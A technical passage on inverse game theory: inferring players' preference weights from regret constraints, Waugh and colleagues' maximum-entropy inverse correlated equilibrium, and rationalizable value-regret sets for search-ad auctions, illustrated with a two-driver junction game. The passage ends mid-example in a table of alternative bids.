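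In record C the two inequalities are $10p + c \ge 0$ and $100p + 10c \le 0$. Together they force $c = -10p$, so a crash matters exactly 10 times as much as progress, in the opposite direction. But they no longer determine the sign of $p$. A driver with $p = -1$ and $c = 10$, who dislikes getting through and enjoys crashing, would have no regret, and neither would a driver with $p = 1$ and $c = -10$. Both are exactly indifferent between going and stopping in record C, because reversing all of an indifferent driver's preferences leaves them indifferent. The observer needs to know from another source that drivers like to get through in order to determine the sign.

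### Why mixed play informs

The three records differ in the risks that the drivers faced. Write $k = -c/p$ for the cost of a crash relative to progress, with $p$ positive. If the other driver goes with probability $q$, going is at least as good as stopping when

$$q \le \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Drivers therefore go only when the risk is at or below this threshold and stop only when it is at or above it. In record A, they went when the risk was 0 and stopped when it was 1, which is consistent with any threshold. In record B, they went when the risk was 1/9 (0.04 out of 0.36) and stopped when it was 1/2, so $k$ is between 1 and 8. In record C, the risk was 1/11 whether they went or stopped, so the threshold must be exactly 1/11.

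The drivers in record C choose independently, each going with probability 1/11, and their joint play is a Nash equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues state that in such play, all the actions a player uses must be equally good, which gives the observer an equation for each. An unused action gives only an inequality, because it may be slightly worse or disastrous. Regular play is therefore uninformative, since someone who always does the same thing, or always follows a reliable signal, never shows how close they came to choosing the alternative. An observer learns less about what players would risk when the players can predict each other better.

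Record C also shows how much the choice of normalisation matters once the observer tolerates some regret. With $p = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, $k$ may lie anywhere between about 9.9 and 11.2. If the observer instead scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, an equally natural convention, the same tolerance allows any $k$ above about 8.8 when $p$ is positive. Even a driver who cared only about crashes ($p = 0$ and $c = -1$) would pass, because crashes occur in only one meeting in 121, so the regret is 1/121, or about 0.008.

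With three or more actions, seeing how a player responds to every possible risk may still not be enough to determine the weights. Suppose driver 1 can also creep forward and the observer treats every payoff as unknown. The two versions of driver 1's utilities below differ only in the payoffs from going.

| Driver 1's action | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 |
| **Creep** | −1 | 2 |
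| **Go** (first version) | −3 | 3 |
| **Go** (second version) | −21 | 12 |

In both versions, stopping is best if driver 2 stops with a probability below 1/3, creeping is best between 1/3 and 2/3, and going is best above 2/3. Zero swap regret requires only that each action was a best response to the risk at the time, so the same joint play has zero swap regret in both versions. But a collision at full speed lowers the driver's utility by 3 in the first version and 21 in the second, and no change of units turns one version into the other. Alanqary and colleagues prove that in some games this ambiguity remains even for a mediator who can make any recommendation but sees only players' best responses. The missing information is in the mistakes, since going at the wrong moment would lose the driver more utility in the second version.

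### Utility changes that leave regret unchanged

No behaviour of the kind considered so far, mistaken or not, can reveal how a player feels about things that only the others control. Suppose $h$ is any function of the other players' actions, and player $i$'s utility changes from $u_i(a)$ to $u_i(a) + h(a_{-i})$. The gain from replacing $x$ by $y$ in a given cell becomes

$$\bigl[u_i(y, a_{-i}) + h(a_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[u_i(x, a_{-i}) + h(a_{-i})\bigr] = u_i(y, a_{-i}) - u_i(x, a_{-i}).$$

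The addition cancels because a deviation doesn't change anyone else's actions. Internal, swap and external regret are therefore unchanged for every possible joint play. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call this part of a game its nonstrategic component, and they call games that differ only in this part strategically equivalent.

A short feature list may hide the problem. The junction game assumes that a driver who stops gets a utility of 0 whatever the other driver does, which rules out any term that depends only on the other driver's action. Suppose the observer adds such a term as a third feature, equal to 1 whenever the other driver goes, for drivers who are annoyed to see anyone else enter the junction. The feature has the same value whether the driver stops or goes, so its weight cancels out of every gain from changing actions. The drivers'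 behavior at the junction therefore can't show whether that weight is zero, slightly negative or enormous.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The second column of utilities below subtracts 4 from the first whenever the other player cooperates.

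| What happens | Player's utility | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, switching from cooperation to defection gains 2 in both versions (5 − 3 and 1 − (−1)). If the other player defects, it gains 1 in both. All regrets are therefore the same in the two versions, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium in each. But mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation in the original game, while it is the best outcome for both after the change.

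An observer who sees two people defect every time therefore cannot tell whether they are trapped or content. Forcing them to cooperate would help them if they are trapped and harm them if they are content. Candogan and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, some nonstrategic change makes those equilibria exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off.

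Even the value of playing cautiously depends on this hidden part. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) study maximin players, who choose the strategy with the best worst-case outcome. For any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, they construct a strategically equivalent game in which the equilibrium payoffs are unchanged and two maximin players would each do at least as well as in the equilibrium. We therefore cannot tell from regret alone whether people would have been better off playing more cautiously.

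Watching people learn doesn't reveal their weights either, if they learn by the kind of trial and error that *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) models. Nonstrategic changes don't affect its learning rules, so players would behave the same way at every step in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The paper proves that such players can converge to a mixed equilibrium only if it is efficient, but this notion of efficiency also ignores nonstrategic changes, so it doesn't show whether the players like the outcome.

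The equilibrium that players reach might still reveal something about their welfare. Waugh and colleagues point out that a game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria with very different total utilities. If a group has settled on the one that is best for everyone, that choice is evidence about what they value. Regret constraints don't capture this evidence, because every equilibrium satisfies them.

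The nonstrategic part does not affect how players act when each takes the others' actions as given, but it matters when players can influence one another. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma could sign a binding contract to cooperate, they would sign it in the original version and refuse in the altered one. An observer who had inferred their utilities from regret alone would have no basis for predicting whether they would sign.

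### When no weights fit

The opposite problem is that the cone may contain only the all-zero weights. Waugh and colleagues mention that this can happen because people make mistakes or because the observer's description of their situation is only approximate. Chance variation in a short record can also cause it.

Suppose the drivers play as in record C, with $p = 1$ and $c = -10$, and the observer records 121 meetings. On average, these would include 1 crash, each driver going alone 10 times, and 100 meetings in which both stop. Suppose that by chance driver 1 goes alone 12 times and driver 2 only 8, while the other counts match their averages. If $p = 1$, driver 1's decisions to go imply $c \ge -12$, but the decisions to stop imply $c \le -12.5$. Driver 2's decisions imply $c \ge -8$ and $c \le -8.33$, which is also a contradiction. If $p$ is negative, each driver's inequalities have solutions,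 in which drivers enjoy crashing, but the two drivers' ranges don't overlap. If the drivers share the same weights, the inequalities therefore hold only when both weights are zero.

Under the true weights, driver 1 has a regret of about 0.17 in this record. The smallest regret for any weights with $p = 1$ is 0.033, at $c = -12$. Choosing the weights with the least regret would thus give an answer, though here it overstates the penalty for a crash by a fifth. The method of Feik and colleagues also gives an answer in such cases.

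A wrong feature list can leave only zero in the cone, however long the record is. Suppose driver 2 has a child in the car and minds a crash 20 times as much as getting through, while driver 1 minds it only twice as much. If they choose independently and play a mixed Nash equilibrium, driver 1 goes with probability 1/21 and driver 2 with probability 1/3. The more cautious driver goes more often because each driver's frequency has to make the *other* driver indifferent. Driver 1's behaviour implies $c = -2p$ and driver 2's implies $c = -20p$. An observer who assumes shared weights and has no feature for the child finds that only zero satisfies both equations. A separate feature for crashes with a child on board would remove the contradiction.

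Linear programming can check for an empty cone by determining whether any weights satisfy both the inequalities and the normalisation. For the continuous games mentioned above, *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* gives a similar test, which solves a convex minimisation problem for each player. A solution to the inverse problem exists exactly when every minimum is zero. But neither test distinguishes between noise, mistakes and missing features. Finding weights that fit also doesn't show that the features are right, since a poor list of features may fit if the wrong weight is given to something correlated with what people really care about.

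### What more data can settle

More data reduces sampling error, which can be large even in a record of 100 meetings. The upper limit of 47 on the disutility of a crash is based on the single crash in the 100 meetings, and a second crash would have roughly halved it. If 1 per cent of meetings end in a crash in the long run, about 37 per cent of records of this length will contain no crashes and so set no upper limit.

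Waugh and colleagues prove a bound on how much data is enough. For any deviation and any weights, the gain measured in the record exceeds the true gain by at most $\epsilon \Delta \lVert w \rVert_1$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once the number of observations reaches

$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2\,|\Phi|\,K}{\delta}.$$

Here $|\Phi|$ is the number of deviations, $K$ is the number of features, $\Delta$ is the largest possible regret on any one feature, and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The junction has four switches (two for each driver) and two features, and $\Delta$ is 1. For 95 per cent confidence and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 290 meetings suffice. But with $p = 1$ and $c = -10$, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is 11 and the permitted error is 1.1, which is more than getting through is worth. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 35,000 meetings. The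 bound is a worst case, and it grows slowly with the size of the game. With 10,000 times as many deviations, it would require only about 2.6 times as much data.

Accurate estimates of the gains do not always lead to accurate estimates of the compatible weights. Barbara and colleagues show that the set of compatible payoffs can change abruptly when a player uses an action very rarely. Suppose driver 2 always stops. If driver 1 always goes, any $p \ge 0$ fits, but if driver 1 stops once in a million meetings, zero regret requires stopping to be as good as going, so $p$ must be 0. No record of ordinary length can distinguish these two cases, even though they lead to different conclusions about $p$. An observer needs about 3,000 observations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even an action that someone takes once in a thousand times.

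Barbara and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that players use an action with at least some minimum frequency if they use it at all. They show that the observer then needs enough observations to see every action the players use, plus more to estimate the frequencies. The number needed for estimation quadruples each time the permitted error halves. Allowing a small amount of regret also makes the problem solvable, but the observer then needs more observations as the allowance shrinks.

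More data of the same kind cannot narrow the cone for the true joint play. After a million meetings under the traffic light of record A, the observer knows no more about the ratio of $c$ to $p$ than they would from a description of the light. With play as in record B, the estimated limits on the ratio settle at 1 and 8, and every value between them still fits. To narrow the range further, the observer must assume more about the drivers or see them play a different game.

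## Predicting play without choosing weights

An observer often wants the weights only to predict what the players will do. Choosing one set from all those that fit can then lead to bad predictions. Suppose an observer of the traffic light in record A settles on $c = -2p$, which fits the record, and predicts that the drivers will play the mixed Nash equilibrium for those weights. Each driver would go a third of the time, and they would crash in one meeting out of nine. If the drivers really mind a crash 100 times as much as they value getting through, each would gain about 10.9 per meeting (with $p = 1$) by always stopping instead. The drivers in the record made no mistakes under either set of weights, but the observer predicts large ones because he guessed a ratio that the record does not determine.

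In *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* (2010), Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell proposed a way to predict play without guessing the weights. They look for a predicted probability for every cell of the table, and they require that no player have more swap regret in the prediction than in the record, whatever the weights are. They say that such a prediction preserves the quality of the record.

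### Strong rationality

Waugh and colleagues restated the requirement in 2011 and named it strong rationality. Write $\sigma$ for the observed play and $\hat\sigma$ for the predicted play. For a chosen set of deviations $\Phi$, the prediction is strongly rational if

$$\max_{f \in \Phi}\, w \cdot r_f(\hat\sigma) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \Phi}\, w \cdot r_f(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

As before, $r_f$ is the vector of average changes in the features when a player follows deviation $f$. Each side of the inequality is therefore the largest gain any player can make. The set $\Phi$ normally contains every switch by every player, including the switch from an action to itself, which gains nothing.

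The players' true weights must be among those that the condition covers. If the players' regret under their true weights was at most $\varepsilon$, it is also at most $\varepsilon$ in the prediction. The observer doesn't need to know the weights or $\varepsilon$. The only assumption about the players is still that they prefer less regret to more.

Waugh and colleagues also argue that an observer who knows nothing about the weights must require a prediction to have no more regret than the record under any set of weights. If it has more under even one set, those weights may be the true ones, and the players would then prefer what they did to what the observer predicts. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the observer knowing nothing, and most people watching a junction would rule out weights under which drivers enjoy crashing.

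We need to consider only four imaginary drivers to work out what strong rationality requires in record A. The predicted probabilities of the four cells are $x_{GG}$, $x_{GS}$, $x_{SG}$ and $x_{SS}$.

| Weights | What the driver wants | Regret in record A | Regret in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0,\ c = -1$ | only to avoid crashes | 0 | $x_{GG}$ |
| $p = 1,\ c = 0$ | only to get through | 0 | $x_{SS}$ |
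| $p = -1,\ c = 0$ | not to get through | 0.5 | the larger of $x_{GS}$ and $x_{SG}$ |
| $p = 0,\ c = 1$ | to crash | 0.5 | the larger of $x_{GS}$ and $x_{SG}$ |

The prediction must therefore contain no crashes and no meetings in which both drivers stop, and neither driver may go alone more than half the time. Only the traffic light meets these conditions. We cannot infer the ratio of $c$ to $p$ from Record A, yet the record allows only one strongly rational prediction, and that prediction is correct. This is the best argument for the approach, because it shows that a record can determine the prediction without determining the weights.

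The same four drivers show that record B also allows only itself as a prediction. In a game this small, the method can do little more than repeat the record. It is more useful in large games, where a record of realistic length covers a small part of the table but may still be long enough to estimate the regrets.

### Replacing the weights with averages

Strong rationality covers infinitely many weights, so nobody can check it one set at a time. Searching over $w$ and $\hat\sigma$ together is also awkward, because the condition multiplies one unknown by the other and the resulting problem is not convex. Waugh and colleagues found an equivalent condition that doesn't mention weights. For every deviation $f$, the predicted regret vector must be a weighted average of the observed ones:

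$$r_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_{g \in \Phi} \eta_f(g)\, r_g(\sigma), \qquad \eta_f(g) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{g \in \Phi} \eta_f(g) = 1.$$

These constraints are linear in $\hat\sigma$ and $\eta$, so the predictions that satisfy them form a region with flat sides, which Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. In record A, the observed vectors are $(-0.5, 0)$ for switching from Go to Stop, $(0, 0.5)$ for switching from Stop to Go, and $(0, 0)$ for changing nothing. Their weighted averages fill a triangle, and every predicted vector must lie in it. If the prediction included crashes, the vector for switching from Go to Stop would have a negative second entry and fall outside the triangle.

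It is easy to see that the averages guarantee strong rationality. For any $w$, the gain $w \cdot r_f(\hat\sigma)$ is then an average of the observed gains $w \cdot r_g(\sigma)$, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. To prove the converse, the 2011 draft uses duality in linear programming, which pairs every maximisation problem with a minimisation problem:

1. Fix a deviation $f$ and call its predicted vector $b$. Strong rationality requires that $w \cdot b \le \max_g w \cdot r_g(\sigma)$ for every $w$, and likewise for every other deviation.
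2. Look for the worst violation. Choose $w$ and a number $t$ to make $w \cdot b - t$ as large as possible, subject to $t \ge w \cdot r_g(\sigma)$ for every $g$. If no $w$ violates the inequality, the best value is 0, at $w = 0$ and $t = 0$. If some $w$ does, the value has no upper limit, because doubling $w$ and $t$ doubles it.
3. The paired problem has one unknown $\eta(g) \ge 0$ for each constraint. It has nothing to minimise. A solution is any set of $\eta(g)$ that add up to 1 and satisfy $b = \sum_g \eta(g)\, r_g(\sigma)$.
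4. By the duality theorem, the maximum in step 2 is finite exactly when the paired problem has a solution. The inequality therefore holds for every $w$ exactly when $b$ is a weighted average of the observed vectors.

An observer who does know something about the weights can relax the condition. In the longer version of the paper, Waugh and colleagues require good predictions only for weights in a known convex set $K$ that contains zero, such as a cone. The predicted vector may then differ from an average of observed vectors, provided that no weights in $K$ count the difference as a gain. In symbols,

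$$r_f(\hat\sigma) - \sum_{g} \eta_f(g)\, r_g(\sigma) \in -K^*,$$

where $K^*$ is the dual cone, the set of all vectors whose product with every weight vector in $K$ is at least zero. If $K$ contains all weights, $K^*$ contains only the zero vector and the original condition returns. If the observer knows only that no weight is negative, the equation becomes an inequality, and each entry of the predicted vector must be at most the average. At the junction, the observer could use this version by counting crashes avoided instead of crashes, so that more of each feature is better.

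The observer can also be stricter about which observed deviations the average can include. Suppose a biased traffic light lets driver 1 go 60 per cent of the time and driver 2 go the other 40 per cent. If the average for one driver's switch can include the other driver's switches, the prediction may divide the right of way in any proportion from 60:40 to 40:60. If it can include only that driver's own observed switches, only the correct prediction remains. Waugh and colleagues describe this as measuring the quality of play by the sum of the players' regrets instead of by the largest regret.

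The strictest version compares each deviation only with itself, requiring $r_f(\hat\sigma) = r_f(\sigma)$ for every $f$. Predicted and observed regret are then equal under all weights, but the condition is stronger than equal regret requires. The longer version gives the example of a single player who can earn 0 from one action or 1 from either of two others, and who always picks the same good action. A prediction that the player always picks the other good action has the same regret but fails the strict test. In the 2010 paper, Waugh and colleagues had already warned that this version generalises badly when there are few players, because it has more constraints than the table has cells and the prediction copies the observed play.

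### Choosing the prediction with maximum entropy

In a large game, infinitely many predictions are usually strongly rational. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy,

$$H(\hat\sigma) = -\sum_a \hat\sigma(a) \log_2 \hat\sigma(a),$$

which is highest when every cell is equally likely. The idea, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to assume no more pattern than the constraints demand. Because entropy is strictly concave and the polytope is convex, there is exactly one such prediction.

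The maximum-entropy prediction also has the smallest worst-case average log-loss, where the worst case is taken over all strongly rational behaviour by the players. When cell $a$ occurs, the log-loss is $-\log_2 \hat\sigma(a)$ bits, which is one bit if the predicted probability was 1/2 and three bits if it was 1/8. Waugh and colleagues take this result from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

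To see why this holds, let $\sigma^*$ be the maximum-entropy prediction and $\sigma$ any other play that the constraints allow. A small step from $\sigma^*$ towards $\sigma$ stays inside the polytope, so it cannot increase entropy. The rate at which entropy changes along this path is the loss of $\sigma^*$ when the players play $\sigma$, minus $H(\sigma^*)$, so the loss is at most $H(\sigma^*)$. Any other prediction loses more than $H(\sigma^*)$ if the players play $\sigma^*$, so its worst case is worse. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* extends the principle to games with several states and gives an equivalent guarantee, that a gambler who bets on the players' actions at uniform odds and follows the maximum-entropy prediction has the best worst-case growth rate.

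None of this implies that people's play maximizes entropy. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007), which had earlier used entropy to select an equilibrium in games with known payoffs, suggested that it might, because some players want to be hard to predict. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, no player can become less predictable to the others by changing only how they respond to the others' actions, if the result must still be a correlated equilibrium. This reason may apply to poker players, but not to drivers at a junction, who would rather be predictable.

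### An example with one feature

The 2010 paper tests the idea on Chicken, the junction game with $p = 1$ and $c = -10$. In the demonstrated play, one driver goes alone 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, as at the biased light. The observer uses a single feature, the true payoff, so the unknown weight is one number that sets only the scale and the sign. The observer therefore in effect knows that a crash is ten times as bad as getting through is good.

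If the weight is positive, the recorded play has no regret, so the prediction must be a correlated equilibrium. A negative weight gives the recorded play a great deal of regret, which makes the condition easy to meet. The prediction is therefore the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium of Chicken. The constraints that matter are that neither driver gains by switching from Go to Stop, which requires $10x_{GG} \le x_{GS}$ for driver 1 and $10x_{GG} \le x_{SG}$ for driver 2. Uniform play violates these constraints, and the maximum-entropy prediction satisfies them with equality.

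| | Both go | Driver 1 goes alone | Driver 2 goes alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated play | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Prediction printed in the paper | 0.037 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| Exact maximum-entropy equilibrium | 0.033 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.299 |

The printed prediction is only close to a correlated equilibrium, though Waugh and colleagues call it one. Each driver would gain $10(0.037) - 0.333 = 0.037$ per meeting by switching from Go to Stop, which is too much to be a rounding error. This may be because their algorithm only approximates the answer.

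The exact equilibrium has an entropy of 1.74 bits, so this prediction loses at most 1.74 bits per meeting on average, whichever correlated equilibrium the drivers play. On the demonstrated play it loses 1.58 bits, compared with 2 bits for treating all four cells as equally likely and 0.97 for copying the record. The guarantee is modest, and the prediction also puts the crash rate at one in thirty meetings, although the drivers never crashed in the record.

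### The dual program and its multipliers

To find the prediction in larger games, Waugh and colleagues solve the dual of the entropy problem. The polytope has one equation for each deviation and feature, and the dual attaches a price, called a multiplier, to each equation. The prices for deviation $f$ form a vector $\theta_f$ with one entry per feature. Write $r_f(a)$ for the change in features that $f$ causes in the single cell $a$. The dual problem is to minimise

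$$\sum_{f \in \Phi} \max_{g \in \Phi}\, \theta_f \cdot r_g(\sigma) \;+\; \ln \sum_a \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{f \in \Phi} \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Bigr).$$

Its solution gives the prediction directly:

$$\hat\sigma(a) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{f \in \Phi} \theta_f \cdot r_f(a)\Bigr).$$

A cell is therefore unlikely if the players would gain much there from deviations with large multipliers. An exponential is never zero, so the formula cannot describe a prediction that gives a cell zero probability, as the prediction for record A does. In such cases the formula holds only for the cells that remain possible. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) make this point about a closely related model in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

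The multipliers can be found by gradient descent. Starting from any $\theta$, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the prediction $\hat\sigma$ from the current multipliers.
2. For each deviation $f$, treat $\theta_f$ as if it were the players' weights, and find the observed deviation $g$ that would have gained most under them.
3. Subtract a small multiple of $r_g(\sigma) - r_f(\hat\sigma)$ from $\theta_f$.

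In Chicken, all multipliers can start at zero, which makes the four cells equally likely. Each driver would then gain $10(0.25) - 0.25 = 2.25$ on average by switching from Go to Stop, but no deviation would have gained anything in the recorded play. The multiplier on this switch therefore rises, making crashes less likely, until it reaches $\ln(10)/21$, or about 0.11, where the predicted gain is zero. The multiplier on switching from Stop to Go stays at zero because drivers would lose by that switch. Ortiz and colleagues explain that a multiplier in this kind of equilibrium can be positive only if the player is indifferent about the switch.

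The dual is usually much smaller than the original problem. Waugh and colleagues tested their method on a routing game with seven drivers, four routes each and four features. Such a game has 112 switches, counting each action's switch to itself, so the dual has 448 multipliers. The original problem has 28,928 unknowns, including 16,384 cell probabilities. Each step of the algorithm must still add up a term for every cell, unless the game's structure allows shortcuts, for example when each player's utility depends on only a few neighbours.

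### What the multipliers say about preferences

Each $\theta_f$ has the same form as a set of weights, and Waugh and colleagues interpret it as one. The method therefore produces a utility vector for every deviation, although the players are assumed to share a single one. The 2011 draft combines the vectors into one estimate, $\hat w$, by taking a weighted average. Each vector's share is proportional to the total size of its entries, and any remaining share goes to the zero vector.

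The draft calls the average a natural estimate but doesn't prove that it is near the true weights, and the average can even be incompatible with the record. In record B, the compatible weights make a crash between 1 and 8 times as bad as getting through is good. The optimal dual solution with the smallest multipliers has $\theta = (0, -1.04)$ for each driver's switch from Go to Stop and zero for everything else. Averaging gives a multiple of $(0, -1)$, which describes a driver who cares only about crashes. Such a driver would have had a regret of 0.04 in record B, since never going would have avoided every crash. Other optimal dual solutions give different averages but the same prediction.

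The abstract of the 2011 draft claims that the technique can achieve the goal of "recovering a reward function". The abstract of the longer version claims only that it can predict and generalise behaviour, and the text of that version leaves out the averaging. The theory supports only the narrower claim. Goktas and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those for inferring a game's parameters, though they add that it also aims to reproduce the observed behaviour.

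### How many observations the method needs

The method uses the record only to calculate the average regret vectors, so the observer needs enough data to estimate those averages and not the probability of every cell. In the 2011 draft, Waugh and colleagues prove the guarantee given earlier for the junction, but with a larger number of observations:

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2\,|\Phi|\,K}{\delta}.$$

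Here $K$ is again the number of features. For the routing game, with a permitted error of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 1,960 observations. The game has 16,384 possible outcomes, so an observer who tried to estimate the whole distribution by counting would have no data on at least 88 per cent of them.

The bound in the longer version has $1/(2\epsilon^2)$ in place of $2/\epsilon^2$ and requires only about 490 observations. Both proofs use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, given the range of a single observation. In the 2011 proof, the regret on a feature can be anywhere from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible regret. The later proof assumes a range half as wide, and the required number of observations grows with the square of the width. The smaller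 number is justified at the junction, because switching from Go to Stop can only reduce progress and crashes, and switching from Stop to Go can only increase them. But a driver who changes route may save time on some days and lose it on others, so the 2011 bound is safer for the routing game.

Neither bound indicates how close the predicted probabilities will be to the true ones. In Chicken, the observer would predict a crash in 3.3 per cent of meetings even after a million meetings without one.

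### Preferences among equilibria

In the Chicken prediction, the drivers also lose everything they gained from the light. They average 0.6 and 0.4 per meeting in the demonstrated play, but each averages 0 in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, where losses from crashes cancel the gains from getting through. Strong rationality permits this because neither driver has any regret in either case, and regret constraints cannot capture a group's choice of a good equilibrium. The drivers in the routing game had made such a choice, and Waugh and colleagues note that this is why the method could not learn their behaviour exactly.

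To fix this, they require the prediction to match each player's average features in the record as well as lie in the polytope. Each player then has the same average utility in the prediction as in the record, whatever the weights. In Chicken, the extra equations are $x_{GS} - 10x_{GG} = 0.6$ and $x_{SG} - 10x_{GG} = 0.4$. Adding them gives $x_{GS} + x_{SG} = 1 + 20x_{GG}$. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the prediction has no crashes and no meetings in which both stop, so it is exactly the 60:40 play of the record.

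Matching utilities works well here, but its justification differs from that of strong rationality. Strong rationality follows from the assumption that players prefer less regret, together with the observer's ignorance of the weights. That assumption doesn't imply that players will keep the same average travel time or number of crashes, and a changed game may have no play that matches the old averages. When payoffs are known, *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (2012) offers another option, which is to add a term to the entropy that favours equilibria with some chosen property, such as high total utility. But with unknown weights, an observer could not tell which equilibria have high total utility.

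### The effect of extreme weights

Guarding against every possible set of weights can make a prediction too confident. Suppose 1 per cent of meetings at the junction end in a crash, but a record of 100 meetings contains none. A driver who cares only about crashes has no regret in this record and would have some in any prediction that includes a crash. A strongly rational prediction must therefore give crashes a probability of zero, so its log-loss becomes infinite if one occurs. Such weights are unrealistic, because someone who cared only about avoiding crashes would not drive. If the observer assumes that no driver minds a crash more than 100 times as much as getting through, the prediction can include about one crash in 200 meetings.

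But extreme weights also tie the prediction to the record. An observer of record A who correctly assumed that a crash is between 5 and 10 times as bad as getting through is good would rule out far fewer predictions. Of those left, the one with the greatest entropy would be the Chicken equilibrium above, in which drivers crash in 3.3 per cent of meetings and both stop in 30 per cent. An observer who knew nothing about the weights would have predicted the light exactly. Here, knowing more about the drivers makes the prediction worse, because it leaves more predictions possible and maximizing entropy selects one that includes behaviour nobody has seen.

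To reduce overconfidence, Waugh and colleagues' 2011 draft lets the prediction miss each equation of the polytope by a slack $\nu$, at a penalty of $C$ per unit. The prediction's regret then exceeds that of the record by at most $\nu\lVert w \rVert_1$. In the dual, the penalty limits the total size of the multipliers to $C$, which keeps every probability above zero. They recommend a $C$ at least as large as $\lVert w^* \rVert_1$, the total size of the true weights, which is unknown to an observer who knows nothing about the weights. In that case, they suggest first solving the problem without slack and using the size of $\hat w$ as a substitute.

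Zhao and colleagues have tested a similar combination of slack and entropy in games with known payoffs. Their model allows a separate amount of regret for each action of each player and selects the joint distribution of play with maximum entropy. More slack brings the prediction closer to equal probabilities for all cells. They compared the model with logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but independently of one another. The slack model fitted human play better in twelve experimental games, but it did worse in games between humans and AI systems for which the joint distribution had been constructed from independent choices. The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the slack to fit the same play on which they scored the model. With two players and two actions each, the model has four adjustable numbers to fit a distribution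 with only three free probabilities.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium as the true behaviour when they generate data for a simulated Chicken game. This is convenient for testing estimation methods, but it assumes that players behave this way and provides no evidence that they do. One of the methods they compare is also called ICE and performs poorly. In one traffic simulation it was 41.8 per cent accurate, against 86.4 per cent for their own method. That ICE is a linear program for estimating utilities, which Bestick and colleagues published in 2013, so the result is not evidence against the polytope of Waugh and colleagues.

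## Reporting every preference that fits

An auctioneer may want to know what a click is worth to an advertiser, and a regulator may want to know whether a seller's costs could justify its prices. A prediction of play does not answer these questions about preferences. When many weights fit the record of play, the observer can report all of them. A single estimate is easier to use, but it depends partly on an assumption, and a reader who sees only the estimate cannot tell how much of it comes from the players' behaviour.

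The observer also has to decide how much regret to allow, which is awkward to fix in advance because players differ in skill and experience and an outsider cannot see how well they have learned. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) treat the amount of regret as a second unknown. They call a value and a regret level a rationalizable pair if a player with that value would have had at most that much regret in the record. The rationalizable set contains all such pairs. In the record of 100 meetings at the junction, with $p = 1$, driver 1's set includes crash weights of −10 with zero regret and −100 with a regret of 0.52. The observer can report both without deciding whether the driver minds crashes less or made a mistake.

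### An advertiser's value per click

Nekipelov and colleagues study the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space. Each search triggers an auction in which advertisers bid an amount per click. The search engine ranks them by their bids multiplied by a quality score, and higher positions on the page attract more clicks. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the same position. In this format, called a generalised second-price auction, advertisers often do best by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so an observer cannot read their values directly from their bids.

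The observer knows the rules, the bids and how often people click on each position, so they can work out what would have happened if one advertiser had bid differently. The only unknown in the advertiser's utility is $v$, the value of a click, which Nekipelov and colleagues assume stays the same throughout the record. If the advertiser receives an average of $P$ clicks and pays an average of $C$ per auction, its average utility is $vP - C$.

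Now take an alternative bid $b'$ and suppose the advertiser had used it in every auction. Write $\Delta P(b')$ for the resulting change in average clicks and $\Delta C(b')$ for the change in average payment. The advertiser has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

This is external regret, since each alternative is one fixed bid. Nekipelov and colleagues consider it a natural standard because advertisers choose their bids without seeing the others' bids, so they cannot adjust to them auction by auction.

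On a graph with $v$ on the horizontal axis and $\varepsilon$ on the vertical axis, each alternative bid gives a straight line, and the pairs that satisfy its inequality form the half-plane on or above that line. The rationalizable set is the intersection of these half-planes. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because any average of two pairs that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it.

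The following example has two alternative bids.

| Bid | Clicks per auction | Payment per auction | Change in clicks | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.8 | 2.00 | +0.3 | +1.00 |
| Observed | 0.5 | 1.00 | | |
| Lower | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.3 | −0.75 |

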